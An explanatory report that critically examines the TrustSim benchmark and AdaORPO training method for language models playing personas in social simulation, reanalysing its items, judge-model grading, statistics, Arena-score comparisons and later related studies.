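# Yue Huang and co-authors on the reliability of large language models in social simulation

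## What does TrustSim test, and how?

In social simulation, researchers have language models play people to study how people think or behave. A researcher writes a short description of a character, called a persona, and gives it to the model as a standing instruction. The model then answers questions as that character or interacts with other simulated characters over many turns. When its answers replace those of a human subject, the model serves as a human proxy.

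*Social Science Meets LLMs* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) lists 29 works of this kind, in which models play voters in American and European elections, patients and doctors, schoolchildren, stock traders, peer reviewers and US senators. In one project, CompeteAI, simulated restaurants compete for simulated customers in a virtual town.

The appeal of simulating people is mostly practical, since human subjects are hard to recruit and some experiments on them would be unethical. Hou, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior and Inform Public Health Policy?*, used vaccine hesitancy to test whether simulated people could reduce the need for human trials of public policies. Cost also matters. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, describe simulated respondents as a cheap way to estimate answers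 while a survey is still being designed.

All of this depends on the model staying in character. Huang and colleagues give the example of a simulated fifth grader who solves a calculus problem that should be too hard. The harm this does depends on how the simulation is used. Lu and Wang (2024), for instance, used simulated students to help evaluate test questions. If the simulated weak students can draw on everything the model knows, a hard question will look easy, and the researcher may have no way of noticing.

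Models also tend towards mainstream behaviour, which Wu, Peng and colleagues call the "average persona" problem in *Position: LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*. As a result, a simulated crowd may match a real one in the aggregate while its individual members are wrong.

TrustSim is a set of test questions that Huang and co-authors wrote to measure how reliably language models simulate people. They count a simulation as reliable if the model's responses fit the persona and agree with one another. The test contains no human data, so it can't show whether real people of that description would respond the same way.

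Yue Huang, the lead author, began a doctorate in computer science at the University of Notre Dame in 2024, according to Huang's *Curriculum Vitae*. Huang had already led TrustLLM, a benchmark of the trustworthiness of language models. The TrustSim preprint appeared in October 2024. Huang's *Publications* page also lists *Exposing and Patching the Flaws of Large Language Models in Social Character Simulation*, a paper by the same eleven people, in the same order, at the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling. It is very probably the published version of the preprint under a new title. This report uses the preprint's item counts and scores, which may differ in the conference version.

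### What an item contains

The dataset has 740 items, spread fairly evenly over ten subjects: psychology, sociology, economics, political science, history and linguistics, communication studies, organizational behavior, ethics and moral psychology, educational studies, and law. TrustSim is broader but less deep than earlier tests of role-play, which tended to cover a single aspect. One of them deals only with character knowledge. Its published version, *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors* (2025), reports that even the latest models struggled to detect such errors, especially where the knowledge was familiar.

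Each item has six components. The preprint's own example concerns a shy student:

| Component | Purpose | The student item |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Sets out the situation | A high-school student in an international class has limited English, struggles with the courses and dares not ask questions |
| System prompt | Gives the model its persona | The same description, addressed to the model as "you" |
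| Questions | Elicit two responses from the character | Self-report: would you seek help and join study groups, or cope alone? Open-ended: what would you do about academic difficulties in an unfamiliar university? |
| Evaluation trait | Names the aspect under test | Academic trouble that stems from difficulty adapting to a new culture |
| Explanation (the expected answer) | Describes how the character should respond | The student feels inferior or shy and does not seek help, so the problems grow |
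| Dimension | Names the subject | Educational studies |

The character answers a closed self-report question by picking an answer, and a related open-ended question by describing in its own words what it would do. Every item is single-turn, with one persona, one question and one response, so the model presumably answers each question without seeing its answer to the other.

Suppose the model, playing the student, answers that it would cope alone. That matches the expected answer, so it passes. Suppose it then answers the open-ended question with a sensible plan to find a tutor, visit the teacher after class, and join a conversation group. This response fails because it poorly imitates someone too frightened to raise a hand. The item counts as inconsistent because one response passed and the other did not.

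The example has some flaws. The student attends high school, but the open-ended question and the expected answer both refer to a university. The preprint describes self-report questions as yes-or-no, but this one offers a choice between two courses of action. More seriously, the open-ended question asks what measures the student would take "to adapt and improve", which implies that the student takes some, while the expected answer is that the student does not seek help. A model could fail simply by answering the question as written. This is only one of 740 items, but Huang and co-authors chose it as their illustration.

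### Writing the items

Eight PhD students did the work in three steps. They first read the literature on social simulation and brainstormed scenarios and characters with language models, such as teachers, students and principals for educational studies. The main rule at this stage was that the persona should change the answer. If a model would give much the same response without a persona, the item cannot show whether the model is playing the character.

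In the second step, the students wrote the items by hand, drawing on social science books and papers. Each character description is based on one or more of seven attributes: characteristic (temperament), knowledge, culture, value, time, capability and social status. The preprint's example for "value" is an ancient Egyptian scribe who takes pupils. Scribes held writing to be sacred, so this one would probably turn ordinary people away. In its example for "time", a child in the middle of China's Cultural Revolution should not expect to go to school. In its example for "social status", a rich man would never pocket $100 that fell on the ground.

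Some of these attributes determine the answer more firmly than others. A historian could check the answers for the Egyptian scribe or the Chinese child against the historical record, but the answer for the honest rich man depends on the item writer's idea of what rich people are like.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then edited the sentences for clarity and logic, and four people reviewed each item. They checked that the character was distinctive enough to make a useful test. For example, a corrupt judge would qualify, but a "just" one would not, because people already expect judges to be fair. They also checked that the two questions in each pair belonged together, and all four had to agree that the expected answer was valid.

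The requirement that all four reviewers agree on an item may have been less strict than it sounds. The reviewers came from the same group of eight students who built the dataset, so they were not an independent panel. Huang and colleagues say the students had professional English and experience in reviewing literature, and had them read related work in AI and social science before the review, but do not describe them as social scientists. Reviewers also skipped any item whose accuracy they could not verify. It is unclear how skipping was compatible with requiring all four to agree, and the preprint does not include a count of the items the panel rejected.

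The preference for corrupt judges over just ones fills the dataset with characters who depart from the polite, sensible and helpful manner that developers train into their models. This makes TrustSim a harder test than a random sample of ordinary people would be, and probably a more informative one about role-play itself. But a failure rate on TrustSim is not an estimate of the failure rate in, say, a simulated opinion poll.

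The single-turn format also limits the test. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Jen-tse Huang (a different researcher from Yue Huang) and colleagues (2025) audited 42 studies of simulated societies against six principles of valid design, which concern the agents' profiles, interaction, memory, control, unawareness and realism. They found that 90.7% of the studies broke at least one. TrustSim bears mainly on the first, the profile. Its characters don't interact with other agents and have nothing to remember, so a model could do well on it and still lose its persona in the tenth round of a long simulation. Yue Huang and colleagues also say that models sometimes fail to keep up a persona in prolonged interactions.

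### Two questions for one character

The pairing of questions comes from earlier work by some of the same people. In *Quantifying AI Psychology* (2024), Yuan Li, Huang and four others gave language models personality tests and pointed out that a model's answers about itself may not match its behavior. A model might choose "extraverted" as its trait and then come across as introverted in conversation. This is a serious problem for a social scientist who gives questionnaires to simulated people, because their answers would be a poor guide to how they behave in the experiment that follows.

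TrustSim applies the idea to characters the model is assigned to play. The self-report question is meant to capture the character's "thoughts" and the open-ended question its "behaviors". Huang and co-authors treat disagreement between the two answers as a sign that the model has no stable understanding of the role.

The labels overstate what the questions measure, though. In the student item, the open-ended answer is still a statement about what the student would do, because the model is never placed in a simulated classroom where it must ask for help or keep quiet. Both questions therefore collect self-descriptions, one short and one long, so TrustSim could miss the gap that Li and colleagues described. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) examines that gap more directly by comparing the stated beliefs of role-playing agents with their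 behaviour in simulations of human trust.

### Verdicts and measures

GPT-4o graded the responses, acting as a judge model. For each one, it received the persona, scenario, question, expected answer and response, and had to write an analysis before returning either "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied". The prompt calls for judgment "as strict as possible" but sets a fairly lenient bar, since a response passes if most of it aligns with the expected answer.

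Open-ended responses also received a grade from 1 to 5 under a second prompt, where 1 means unsatisfactory, 3 satisfactory and 5 outstanding. Only a response that completely matches the expected answer can receive a 5. Because the two prompts are separate, the grade can conflict with the verdict.

From these judgments Huang and colleagues compute three measures:

- The satisfaction rate is the share of responses that the judge model finds in line with the expected answer.
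- The rating score is the grade from 1 to 5, averaged over open-ended responses.
- The inconsistency rate is the share of items on which exactly one of the two responses satisfies the judge, or $N_{\text{inconsistent}} / N_{\text{total}}$.

The preprint is not consistent about the satisfaction rate. Its text defines the rate as the share of items on which both responses fit the persona. Its results table gives two rates for each model, one per question type. The difference matters. Take a model that passes 80% of the self-report questions and 80% of the open-ended ones. The share of items on which it passes both could lie anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on whether its failures fall on the same items. The inconsistency rate supplies the missing information. If $a$ and $b$ are the two separate rates and $I$ is the inconsistency rate, then

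$$\text{share passing both} = \frac{a + b - I}{2}$$

With an inconsistency rate of 20%, the model in this example passes both questions on 70% of items. The separate rates in the table will always be at least as high as the combined rate defined in the text, and usually higher, so they make the models look somewhat better.

The inconsistency rate is also meaningful only alongside the satisfaction rates, because a model that failed both questions on every item would get a perfect score of zero.

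### How far can the judge be trusted?

In this study, GPT-4o polished the items, graded the responses, and was one of the 14 models tested. As a grader, it may favour its own answers, or answers that resemble its phrasing in the items.

However, the judge could compare each response with a written expected answer that four people had approved. On self-report questions this comparison is almost mechanical, because the student either seeks help or does not. GPT-4o's own grades also placed it tenth of the 14 models on self-report questions and ninth on open-ended ones. This makes gross favouritism unlikely, though its correct rank is unknown without human grades.

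Open-ended responses leave more room for error, and the preprint includes an apparent example. The question is how the character, a narcissistic psychologist, handles colleagues' differing opinions. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, answered that it tends to dismiss others' ideas because of its intellectual superiority, but softened this by mentioning an open mind. GPT-4o gave the response a 1. A low grade is defensible, but GPT-4o's reasons do not fit the response. It described a curious, diplomatic psychologist eager to understand other perspectives, and overlooked the plain admission of dismissiveness. Either GPT-4o misread the response or the preprint pairs the verdict with the wrong one. GPT-4o's verdict on GPT-4o-mini's answer to the same question fits much better. In that answer, the psychologist picks apart colleagues' arguments and finds them lacking in depth. GPT-4o gave it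 a 4, withholding the last point because of some diplomatic language.

Huang co-authored *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), which set out to quantify the biases of judge models. The TrustSim preprint cites that work as its reason for making the judge analyse each response before giving a verdict. Using a newer judge would not necessarily solve the problem. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary language models with reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, and found that the reasoning models were still susceptible to judging biases.

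More importantly, the preprint also omits any comparison between GPT-4o's verdicts and those of human graders. Such omissions were typical at the time. De Wynter's *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* assessed over 2,000 works released between 2020 and 2024 and found a rise in the use of language models as evaluators and in claims about reasoning ability made without supporting human evaluation.

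Judging errors affect the inconsistency rate most, because it depends on two verdicts per item. If a model stayed in character on every question but the judge got 5% of its verdicts wrong at random, the two verdicts would differ on about 9.5% of the items, and the model would appear to contradict itself on those items. GPT-4o's real error rate on these items could be lower or higher than 5%. Having two people grade a few hundred of the responses would have given a rough estimate.

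## How well did the 14 models stay in character?

Most of the models stayed in character most of the time. GPT-4o, which judged the responses, passed more than 80% of them on both question types for ten of the 14 models. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B did best, at about 94% on each type, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, with 55.4% on self-report questions. All 14 models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are not a guide to choosing a model today.

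The table lists the models by their satisfaction rate on open-ended questions. A rating score of 4 means "good". The last column gives the preprint's figures for each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and some of those figures are wrong.

| Model | Rating score | Self-report satisfaction (%) | Open-ended satisfaction (%) | Arena score as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.30 | 94.0 | 94.1 | 1,248 |
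| Llama-3-70B | 4.36 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 1,206 |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 4.36 | 87.8 | 92.1 | 1,304 |
| Claude-3.5-sonnet | 4.25 | 88.0 | 91.9 | 1,268 |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | 4.24 | 88.7 | 91.1 | 1,264 |
| Claude-3-opus | 4.15 | 87.4 | 88.9 | 1,248 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.11 | 88.1 | 86.0 | 1,182 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.16 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 1,314 |
| GPT-4o | 4.24 | 81.0 | 83.3 | 1,338 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 4.14 | 82.2 | 80.9 | 1,187 |
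| GLM-4 | 4.08 | 73.9 | 75.7 | 1,207 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 3.88 | 70.5 | 68.8 | 1,251 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.83 | 66.6 | 63.8 | 1,072 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.77 | 55.4 | 63.5 | 1,107 |

The rating scores look much closer together than the satisfaction rates, and the two measures don't always match. GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-flash both average 4.24, but Gemini-1.5-flash passes on 91% of the open-ended questions and GPT-4o on 83%. GPT-4o's good responses may have earned higher grades, or the two judging prompts may measure different things, but the averages alone don't show which.

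### Which differences are real?

A test of 740 items can only separate models so finely. If the items are a sample of all those the students might have written, a satisfaction rate near 83% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.83 \times 0.17}{740}} \approx 0.014$$

or about 1.4 percentage points. Two models at that level need to differ by roughly 4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, or by somewhat less if they tend to fail the same items. This covers only the luck of which items the test contains. Errors by the judge model come on top.

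Huang and colleagues point out that GPT-4o scored below the smaller and cheaper GPT-4o-mini on both question types. On open-ended questions the gap is 0.03 points, which is less than the 0.14 points that one of the 740 items is worth, presumably because the preprint averages the rates over the ten subjects. The 2.5-point gap on self-report questions could also be due to chance. But the two large Llama models beat GPT-4o by 10 points or more on both types, which is far too much for chance.

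The preprint also reports that most open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did better on self-report questions, while most proprietary models did better on open-ended ones. Eleven of the 14 models fit this pattern, but often by tiny margins. Only Gemini-1.5-pro, Claude-3.5-sonnet and GPT-3.5-turbo have a gap of more than 3 points between the two types. All three are proprietary, so the pattern has some support for proprietary models and very little for open-weight ones.

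Averaged over all models, the rating score varies little by subject, from 4.03 in organizational behavior to 4.22 in sociology. Individual models vary more. GLM-4 averaged 4.25 in sociology but 3.53 in organizational behavior, where both Mistral models fell below 3.5. With around 74 items per subject, a difference of a tenth of a point means little, but a drop of 0.7 is probably real. For someone planning to simulate office workers with one of these models, the organizational behavior score is more informative than the overall average.

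### How a model slips out of character

The narcissistic psychologist described earlier shows how a model can lose a character partway through a reply. Mistral-7B's psychologist starts out arrogant, but after a "However" the reply shifts, and by the end it reads like workplace advice. GPT-4o-mini's psychologist is also polite, and even claims to appreciate collaboration, but the politeness barely hides his disdain. GPT-4o gave Mistral-7B's reply a 1 and GPT-4o-mini's a 4, which is at least the right order.

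Mistral-7B's habit of giving balanced, polite answers leads to the "average persona" problem in a simulation, though few people would object to such answers in ordinary use.

### Inconsistency mostly follows from failure

Huang and colleagues found inconsistency rates around or above 30% across subjects for GPT-3.5-turbo and the two Mistral models, while Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B were highly consistent. They treat inconsistency as a second weakness of the poorer models, which play their roles badly and also contradict themselves when a question changes form.

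However, the satisfaction rates limit how high or low the inconsistency rate can be. With $p$ and $q$ as the two satisfaction rates and $x$ as the share of items on which a model passes both questions, the earlier formula becomes $I = p + q - 2x$. Since $x$ cannot be larger than the smaller of $p$ and $q$, or smaller than either zero or $p + q - 1$, it follows that

$$|p - q| \;\le\; I \;\le\; \min(p + q,\; 2 - p - q)$$

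The next table applies these limits to five of the models. The middle column shows the inconsistency rate, $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$, that would result if passing one question were independent of passing the other.

| Model | Lowest possible inconsistency (%) | If the two results were unrelated (%) | Highest possible inconsistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.1 | 11 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 29 | 36 |
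| Mixtral-8×7B | 2 | 42 | 61 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 45 | 70 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 8 | 49 | 81 |

Llama-3.1-70B had so few failures that it could not have exceeded 12%, however erratic they were. Its high consistency therefore adds little to what the satisfaction rates already show.

For the weak models, an inconsistency rate of 30% is lower than one would expect if results on the two questions were unrelated, because these models tend to fail both questions on the same items. If GPT-3.5-turbo's overall inconsistency rate was 30%, it passed both questions on about 44% of items and failed both on about 26%. Items where it failed both count as consistent.

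Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by comparing the observed inconsistency with the rate for unrelated results:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{I}{p(1-q) + q(1-p)}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. At 30% inconsistency, GPT-3.5-turbo would have a kappa of about 0.38. If Llama-3.1-70B had an inconsistency rate of 8%, its kappa would be 0.29. So Llama could contradict itself far less often and still rate as less consistent after adjusting for its low failure rate. For most researchers, the share of items on which a model passes both questions would be more useful than kappa or the inconsistency rate.

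### Do more capable models stay in character better?

Huang and colleagues conclude that reliability in simulation is "not strongly correlated" with general ability. If they are right, a model's reputation is a poor guide to how well it will simulate people, and progress in general ability may not improve simulations much.

The preprint uses Chatbot Arena scores to measure general ability. On that site, people vote for the better of two replies from unnamed models, and each model's rating is calculated from the votes. The preprint's argument rests on individual cases, with no correlation coefficient reported.

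The preprint's best case for its claim is Llama-3-70B, which beat GPT-4o on the rating score and both satisfaction rates despite an Arena score 132 points lower. (The preprint says it did so in all evaluation settings, but GPT-4o had the higher rating in two of the ten subjects, ethics and linguistics.) The Claude models work against the claim, because Claude-3.5-sonnet did better than Claude-3-opus in simulation and also has the higher Arena score in the preprint's own table, 1,268 against 1,248. The preprint nevertheless calls Claude-3-opus the best-performing Claude model.

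The third case compares Mixtral-8×7B with the smaller Mistral-7B. Their rating scores are almost equal, at 3.88 and 3.83, but Mixtral-8×7B's satisfaction rates are 4 to 5 points higher. Its Arena score is also one of the incorrect Arena scores in the preprint.

The table gives Mixtral-8×7B an Arena score of 1,251. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, reports a score of 1,121 as of December 2023, and *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) lists 1,114. The 1,251 figure may belong to Mistral Large, a much stronger model from the same company. Mistral Large has a score of 1,250 on an archived leaderboard from September 2024, which the software vendor Klu reproduces in *What is the LMSYS Chatbot Arena Leaderboard?*

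The preprint's score for Qwen-2.5-72B, by contrast, is too low. It lists 1,187, which is the score of the older Qwen2-72B in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. That paper lists Qwen-2.5-72B at 1,259, and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists it at 1,257.

Correcting these two entries makes a noticeable difference. The following correlations were calculated for this report from the preprint's printed scores, using 1,114 for Mixtral-8×7B and 1,259 for Qwen-2.5-72B in the second column. A correlation of 1 means that the two measures rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

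| Correlation of Arena score with | As printed | Two entries corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Rating score | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Open-ended satisfaction | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Self-report satisfaction | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Comparing only the order of the models gives lower correlations for the rating score, 0.58 as printed and 0.66 after correction. Even so, calling a correlation of 0.82 "not strongly correlated" is hard to defend. The estimate is imprecise because there are only 14 models, several of them from the same families, but a standard 95% interval still runs from about 0.50 to 0.94.

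Other entries are doubtful too. Klu's snapshot has GPT-4o-mini at 1,273, about 40 points below the preprint's figure. It has the two versions of GPT-4o at 1,263 and 1,285, while the preprint uses 1,338. Using Klu's values for these models as well would raise the correlation with the rating score to about 0.87. The 1,207 listed for GLM-4 matches the score of a proprietary version, but Huang and colleagues tested a small open-weight one. Leaving GLM-4 out hardly changes the overall result.

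The preprint's claim is still partly right. Much of the correlation comes from three weak models, GPT-3.5-turbo, Mixtral-8×7B and Mistral-7B, which rank lowest on both measures. Without them, and with Qwen-2.5-72B corrected, the correlation with the rating score falls to about 0.28. It could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.40 depending on how the other doubtful entries are treated, and with so few models, none of these values is distinguishable from zero. A researcher could have used the Arena score to avoid the worst models in the table, but it would have been little help in choosing among the rest.

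### What later studies found

Later work has tested the link between ability and simulation on many more models, though mostly with a different measure. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) measured how well models predict real people's answers, using data from an international survey of values, a collection of psychology experiments, and an American study in which the same people have answered questions since 1986.

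They first took 85 models with the same architecture and the same source of training text, which differed in size and in the amount of computation used to train them. The comparison ran from $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations. Prediction error fell steadily on all three tasks as computation grew, following the pattern

$$\log(\text{error}) \approx \beta \log(\text{computation}) + \alpha$$

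where $\beta$ is negative when more computation helps. The fitted lines explained between 85% and 97% of the variation in error. Because the architecture and the training text stayed fixed, this is better evidence that scale itself helps than a comparison of commercial models, which differ in many ways at once.

Ziems and colleagues then evaluated 35 open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters to see whether models with lower error made more accurate predictions. They did on most opinion and behavior tasks. Accuracy improved more slowly in forecasting people's later answers and in simulating groups poorly represented in English web text. Simulation of some human biases, including risk aversion, did not improve with scale at all. Training models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters directly on these tasks did not make accuracy rise with size either. The correlation between general ability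 and simulation accuracy ranged from 0 to 0.85 across tasks.

A single correlation can therefore hide differences between tasks. A larger model may become better at predicting an opinion survey but no better at reproducing the biases that an experimental economist wants to study. The models in this part of the study were also base models, which had not yet been trained to be chat assistants, so the results may not fully apply to the kind of model that TrustSim tests.

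Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) did include chat models in *SimBench*. They compared 45 models' predictions with human answers from 20 datasets and also found that larger models generally did better. For eight models with scores on other benchmarks, fidelity to human answers correlated at 0.71 with the Arena score, 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and only 0.48 with a mathematics competition. Eight models are too few to make the exact values reliable, but the results suggest that how well general ability predicts fidelity depends partly on which ability is measured. Broad knowledge may be more useful for simulating people than the abilities that win votes in a chat comparison.

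The closest later comparison for role-play is *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), in which 18 models played fictional characters at four moral levels, with 200 characters at each. A language model judged the responses, as in TrustSim, and deducted points whenever a response clashed with the character's traits. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

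Most of the drop came between the flawed-but-good characters and the egoists, so models struggled once a character was selfish, even if it wasn't evil. In one scene where two scheming rulers should have tried to outwit each other, Claude Opus 4.1 had them trade insults and physical threats, losing the cunning that defines both characters.

Yi and colleagues also concluded that general chat ability poorly predicts skill at playing villains. GLM-4.6 scored highest on villain roles (2.96) and Qwen3-Max lowest (2.33), although their Arena scores differed by one point. Across all 18 models, the correlation between villain and Arena scores is about 0.04.

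This looks like a much stronger version of the TrustSim claim, but part of the difference is probably due to the choice of models. Yi and colleagues tested only leading models, whose Arena scores span 71 points, compared with 266 in the TrustSim table. A narrower range usually weakens a correlation, as happens in TrustSim when the three weakest models are removed. A test of villain roles that included some much weaker models might well find that they play villains worse.

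Yi and colleagues attribute the models' trouble playing villains to safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. This explanation is plausible, and Mistral-7B's open-minded narcissist fits it. However, their study does not isolate the cause, because it does not compare the same model before and after safety training. The ranking also does not simply follow how cautious the models are. The Claude models, which Yi and colleagues describe as strongly safety-aligned, placed between 10th and 16th, ahead of DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max.

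Reasoning before answering did not help either. In seven models that can run with or without explicit reasoning, the villain score was 2.59 without it and 2.57 with it. Hu and colleagues also found no meaningful benefit from extra reasoning when models predicted human answers.

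## How does AdaORPO work, and how much does it help?

To keep models from slipping out of character, Huang and colleagues trained the seven open-weight models from their test on better answers to questions each had failed. This raised satisfaction rates by about 4 points on average. Roughly five-sixths of that gain came from ORPO, an existing training method. The rest came from the adaptive learning rate they added, whose effect is too small to separate from chance.

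### Training on better and worse answers

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a small set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are good responses, and each training step raises the probability the model assigns to their tokens (words and pieces of words). The learning rate sets how much each step changes the model's parameters.

Good examples alone don't teach a model what to avoid. Hong, Lee and Thorne (*ORPO*, 2024) fine-tuned a small model only on the preferred responses in a dialogue dataset and found that the rejected responses became more probable too. The model was learning how such dialogues sound in general. Similarly, a model trained on a convincing narcissist's replies might get better at talking about colleagues but still praise their ideas, which would be out of character.

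Preference training deals with this by using preference pairs, each with a better and a worse response to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, usually follows a round of supervised fine-tuning and compares the model with a frozen copy of itself throughout. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage without the copy, which halves the number of passes through a network for each batch of examples.

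ORPO starts from the average probability per token that the model gives to a response $y$ of $m$ tokens, after a prompt $x$:

$$P(y|x) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)^{1/m}, \qquad \text{odds}(y|x) = \frac{P(y|x)}{1 - P(y|x)}$$

Training then reduces a loss with two parts, where $y_w$ is the better response and $y_l$ the worse one:

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = \underbrace{-\log P(y_w|x)}_{L_{\text{SFT}}} + \lambda \underbrace{\log\left(1 + \frac{\text{odds}(y_l|x)}{\text{odds}(y_w|x)}\right)}_{L_{\text{OR}}}$$

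$L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the better response. $L_{\text{OR}}$ is a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, that shrinks as the better response becomes more likely relative to the worse one. Hong and colleagues write $L_{\text{OR}}$ in an equivalent form that uses a sigmoid function.

Suppose the better response has an average token probability of 0.5 and the worse one 0.4. Their odds are 1 and 0.67, so the penalty is $\log 1.67$, or 0.51. If the worse response's probability falls to 0.25, the penalty drops to 0.29. If the penalty used the ratio of probabilities instead of odds, that probability would have to fall to 0.17 to give the same penalty. Hong and colleagues chose odds because, they argue, a model still learning a new kind of text can degenerate if training suppresses the worse responses too hard. In their comparison, the probability ratio did push those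 responses down much faster.

The weight $\lambda$ also matters. When Hong and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with $\lambda = 0.1$, the preferred responses became more probable, but the rejected ones did not become less probable. With $\lambda = 1$, the model did worse on mathematics and reasoning but better on role-play. Huang and co-authors used 0.1, so their training probably worked mainly by teaching the model to imitate the preferred responses, and a higher value might have suited their purpose better.

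### How AdaORPO chooses its pairs

AdaORPO builds a separate training set for each model, out of that model's own failures:

1. Several models answer every prompt, and GPT-4o gives the responses a verdict and a rating.
2. The method keeps only the prompts on which the model in training got "Not Satisfied".
3. For each of these, it looks at the other models' responses that did satisfy the judge and picks the one with the highest rating.
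4. That response becomes the better half of a preference pair, and the model's own failed response becomes the worse half.
5. The model trains on the pairs in small batches. For each batch, the method multiplies the base learning rate by the average rating of the better responses.

In the earlier example of the narcissistic psychologist, if Mistral-7B's half-humble reply failed, it could be paired with GPT-4o-mini's disdainful one, which GPT-4o rated 4, unless another model had earned a 5. Mistral-7B would then learn to reply more like GPT-4o-mini and less like it did before. In effect, each model learns to imitate whichever other model GPT-4o rated highest on that prompt. GPT-4o also grades the trained models, so some of the improvement may reflect its scoring preferences.

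Step 3 can't be followed as described for self-report responses, because the test gives them a verdict but no rating. Without ratings, there is no highest-rated response to pick and no average rating for step 5. Perhaps Huang and co-authors also rated the self-report responses, or chose among the satisfactory ones at random.

They also call AdaORPO a reinforcement learning algorithm, which is misleading. In reinforcement learning, as most researchers use the term, a model produces new responses during training and receives rewards for them. AdaORPO trains on a fixed set of pairs collected before training. If the model develops a new flaw during training, nothing in those pairs will correct it.

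### Do the formulas match ORPO?

The "OR" in $L_{\text{OR}}$ stands for odds ratio, although Huang and colleagues call it an "ordinal regression loss". Ordinal regression is an unrelated statistical method for predicting ordered categories, such as survey answers from "disagree" to "agree".

Their formula for this term also has a ratio of probabilities where ORPO has a ratio of odds:

$$L_{\text{OR}} = -\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{P_\theta(y_w|p)}{P_\theta(y_j|p)}\right)$$

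Here $p$ is the prompt, $y_j$ is the failed response and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Read literally, the formula is the version that Hong and colleagues tried and rejected.

The formula doesn't make clear whether $P_\theta$ is an average per token, as in ORPO, or the probability of the whole response. *RainbowPO* (2024), which restates ORPO alongside related methods, states the averaging explicitly. Without averaging, switching from probabilities to odds would make almost no difference. A 200-token response with an average token probability of 0.5 has a total probability of about $10^{-60}$, and dividing that by one minus itself barely changes it.

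These are probably mistakes in the write-up, since the method is named after ORPO and training code for ORPO would use the odds. But someone who implemented AdaORPO from the printed equations would get a different method.

### What does the adaptive learning rate adapt to?

The idea behind the adaptive rate is that a model should take larger steps when the examples are better. With a base learning rate $\eta$ and a batch $B$, the rule is

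$$\text{lr} = \eta \cdot r_{\text{avg}}, \qquad r_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{B} r_{y_w}$$

The preprint is ambiguous about $r_{y_w}$. In most of the description it is the rating from 1 to 5, but in one sentence the judge calculates it as the satisfaction rate.

If it is the rating, it hardly varies. Every better response has already satisfied the judge and beaten the other candidates, so nearly all of them should have a 4 or a 5. With the base rate of $8 \times 10^{-6}$, the possible values look like this:

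| Batch of eight better responses | Average rating | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| All rated 4 | 4.0 | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Three rated 4, five rated 5 | 4.6 | $3.7 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| All rated 5 | 5.0 | $4.0 \times 10^{-5}$ |

The highest rate is only 25% above the lowest, and real batches would mostly fall closer together. The training schedule changes the learning rate far more than the ratings do, raising it from zero over the first ten steps and then lowering it steadily until the end. The rule mainly makes the learning rate four to five times higher throughout.

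If $r_{y_w}$ is the satisfaction verdict, it is always 1, because only satisfactory responses can be the preferred response in a pair. The average is then also always 1, which makes AdaORPO identical to ORPO.

Either way, a comparison with plain ORPO at the base rate can't show that adapting the rate is useful. Under the rating interpretation, any advantage could come from larger steps alone. A fair test would run plain ORPO at a constant peak rate of about $3.7 \times 10^{-5}$, which the preprint doesn't do.

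### The gains

Huang and colleagues trained on half of the 740 items and tested on the other half. They trained for 20 epochs (passes through the pairs) with the base learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-6}$ that Hong and colleagues also used. The table gives satisfaction rates in percent, with the largest average gains first. "ORPO" is the same training without the adaptive rate.

| Model | Self-report: before | ORPO | AdaORPO | Open-ended: before | ORPO | AdaORPO |
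|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 66.6 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 63.8 | 70.1 | 70.8 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 70.5 | 77.8 | 79.0 | 68.8 | 74.9 | 76.2 |
| GLM-4 | 73.9 | 79.3 | 80.5 | 75.7 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.1 | 90.0 | 90.2 | 86.0 | 89.3 | 89.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 82.2 | 86.5 | 85.3 | 80.9 | 80.3 | 81.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 93.5 | 94.2 | 94.6 | 93.4 | 94.4 | 95.3 |
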